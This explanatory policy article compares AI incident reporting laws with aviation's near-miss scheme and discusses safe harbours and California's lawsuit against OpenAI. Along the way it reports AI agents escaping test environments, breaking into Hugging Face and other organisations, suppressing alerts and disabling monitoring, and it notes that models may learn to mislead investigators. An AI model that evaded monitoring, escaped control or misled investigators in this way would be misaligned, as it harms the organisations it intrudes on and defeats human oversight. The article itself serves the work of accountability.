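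Lawmakers could limit the burden by giving different duties to different companies. An agent maker such as Replit could file full reports, while its customers would only have to tell Replit about serious harm. Matias and Zhang recommend making reports less burdensome to file and documenting conflicts of interest. They also warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. Reporting laws cannot solve that problem, but requiring independent records would make false accounts easier to detect.

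### What a report should contain and who should read it

SB 53 requires so little detail that OpenAI's first public post about Hugging Face, which left out how long the agents had access, would have nearly met its standard.

In January 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed a fuller set of components for mandatory reports, including the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. CSET also wants an independent agency to investigate facts that cannot be known when the first report arrives. Its earlier paper, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. This suits AI because one party rarely sees the whole incident.

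For an event like the Hugging Face intrusion, Arnold and Llerena would add questions about how hard it was to escape from the test environment, whether the developer had seen similar behaviour before, and how long it took to detect the breach and tell the affected parties. They would let an agency change the questions over time, since some behaviour will become familiar and new kinds will appear.

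Someone then has to decide which reports deserve attention. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and 11 others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, identifies this as one of California's main early choices in implementing SB 53. The paper describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. It calls for the state to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

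The bargain is one-sided if companies rarely have to report anything. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Better sorting won't help if companies don't file reports, so California probably needs to lower its reporting threshold as well. *Trust but Verify* has some influence with the people who will make these decisions, but its contributors have ties to both the state and AI companies. One author now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

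Reports also have to reach people who can act on them. Some state laws limit the sharing of companies' assessments of their internal models. Arnold and Llerena criticise these limits because a state agency may lack the expertise to recognise a national security problem. They note that the EU AI Act allows Europe to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. An American authority could then learn from the EU about an incident that no American law required the developer to report.

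### How aviation separates learning from blame

Supporters of near-miss reporting often cite American aviation, which splits safety work among three agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the rules, NASA collects confidential reports of close calls, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents.

A pilot who accidentally enters the wrong airspace can report it to NASA. TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* explains that NASA removes the identifying details before anyone else sees the report and returns proof of filing. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, a pilot who filed within ten days can normally use that proof to avoid a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

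The scheme has received more than a million reports over roughly 50 years and has never exposed a reporter's identity, according to TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*. These figures are good evidence that people in aviation trust the scheme, but they can't show how much safer it made flying, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over that period.

In accident inquiries, by contrast, the Board can compel an airline to provide evidence and publishes what it finds, so the airline can't hide an accident by filing a confidential report about it. Investigators can write frankly about the probable cause because the Board's conclusion can't be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though the underlying facts can.

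AI lacks several of the conditions behind this success:

- Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, so a report without a name can be truly anonymous. With so few frontier developers, removing the name may not be enough.
- A pilot can report a mistake from memory. An engineer usually needs the employer's transcripts, and sending them out could break a confidentiality agreement.
- An air crash is hard to miss. Most of the organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 had no idea it had happened.
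- No public board has the power to demand an AI developer's records after every serious incident.

The United States has a possible equivalent of NASA. The Vanguard USA reports that, under the October practices, companies can voluntarily share information on control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. NIST is not a regulator, so developers may be more willing to talk to it. But a voluntary guidance document can't protect them from penalties or lawsuits.

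A coalition of more than 120 organisations has proposed another scheme, called SAFE. It would notify affected parties, publish findings without names and preserve nine kinds of evidence, including prompts, tool calls and human approvals. TinyFish, which publishes commentary on AI agents, objects that SAFE lacks the immunity and the neutral record-keeper that aviation relies on. It also warns that an event without the listed evidence may never count as an incident. A small firm with poor logs could therefore look safer than a careful one.

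*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares nine safety-critical industries. According to a summary of the paper, one system can pursue both learning and accountability, but few do so in practice. This finding supports separating near-miss reports from serious-incident reports, as aviation does.

### Safe harbours and the California lawsuit

Companies have reason to fear reporting incidents candidly. As Hoefer points out, a report that reveals what engineers knew and which safeguards failed is also useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor.

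In California, for example, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September, and by 2 October his office had served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses it of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance by failing to secure and monitor its tests.

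According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's own October report that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research on how hard it is to supervise capable models. He wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. Lawyers at a rival company might reasonably conclude that it should publish less, since its disclosures could also be used against it in court.

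Laboratories could also conclude that they should disclose more, because silence carries a legal risk as well. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports Bonta's complaint that OpenAI provided too little detail about dozens of other incidents. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it has been open about its efforts to address the problem. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

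A safe harbour could make companies less afraid to report incidents. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith.

A safe harbour for developers who report incidents could be broad or narrow. Suppose an agent breaks into a garden centre's payroll server, and the developer reports it two days later. Under a broad safe harbour, the developer might not have to pay for the damage. Under a narrow one, nobody could use the report itself against the developer, but the garden centre could still sue and obtain the original transcripts. The narrow version is fairer because the garden centre did nothing wrong and may have no other proof of what the agent did.

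Even a narrow safe harbour should exclude developers that hide evidence or fail to warn victims. It also might not cover public posts like those Bonta cites. Unless the law gave public reports some protection too, a developer could write a frank report for the authority and a vague one for everyone else. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible, since nobody has measured how much protection would make AI companies more candid.

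### Arguments over broad mandates

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) predicted that voluntary sharing would probably be insufficient as companies had more to lose from transparency. In 2026, four developers published accounts of their own agents' misconduct, which partly contradicts this prediction. But outsiders can't tell what else those companies know. TechRadar's columnist counted roughly 30 disclosed cases, but puts the true number at more than 80 based on company reports and other documented cases. Under a voluntary system, the companies that disclose most can also attract the most scrutiny. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out therefore supports requiring every developer to report.

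Critics of broad mandates worry first about too many trivial reports. In hospital studies cited in the same summary of nine industries, 82 percent of safety events caused no injury and fewer than 1 percent caused a serious one. The summary also gives an estimate of 300 near misses for every harmful event. These figures must use different definitions. For 20 harmful AI incidents, the first would imply about 90 reports of harmless ones, which a team of five could read carefully, while the second would imply 6,000, which would be too many for that team.

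Automated alerts would be even less useful as a threshold for reporting. Anthropic's wider search found four serious incidents after an automated scan flagged millions of transcripts. Arnold and Llerena suggest sending brief notices of urgent events and collecting less urgent ones in periodic, anonymised reports. This should keep the volume of reports manageable, but an agent's entry into somebody else's system should always require its own notice.

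Reports could also leak dangerous details, such as a working jailbreak or an unpatched flaw. California exempts its reports from public records requests, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes, but the exemption doesn't protect them from hackers. The first notice to an authority rarely needs the exact attack method. A developer could describe the type of flaw and keep the method on its own systems for investigators to inspect, so that a break-in at the agency would reveal much less.

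Companies complain about conflicting rules, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* confirms that New York, California and the EU set different deadlines. A common form would remove much of the duplication even if the deadlines stayed different. California can also accept an equivalent federal standard in place of its own.

The FRONTIER Act would instead override the states' rules on incident reporting, transparency and outside audits. It is meant to replace three reporting laws with one. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, warns that nothing in the bill ties this override to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency duties, the override could survive and leave developers with no reporting law. One added sentence could make the override lapse if the federal duties do.
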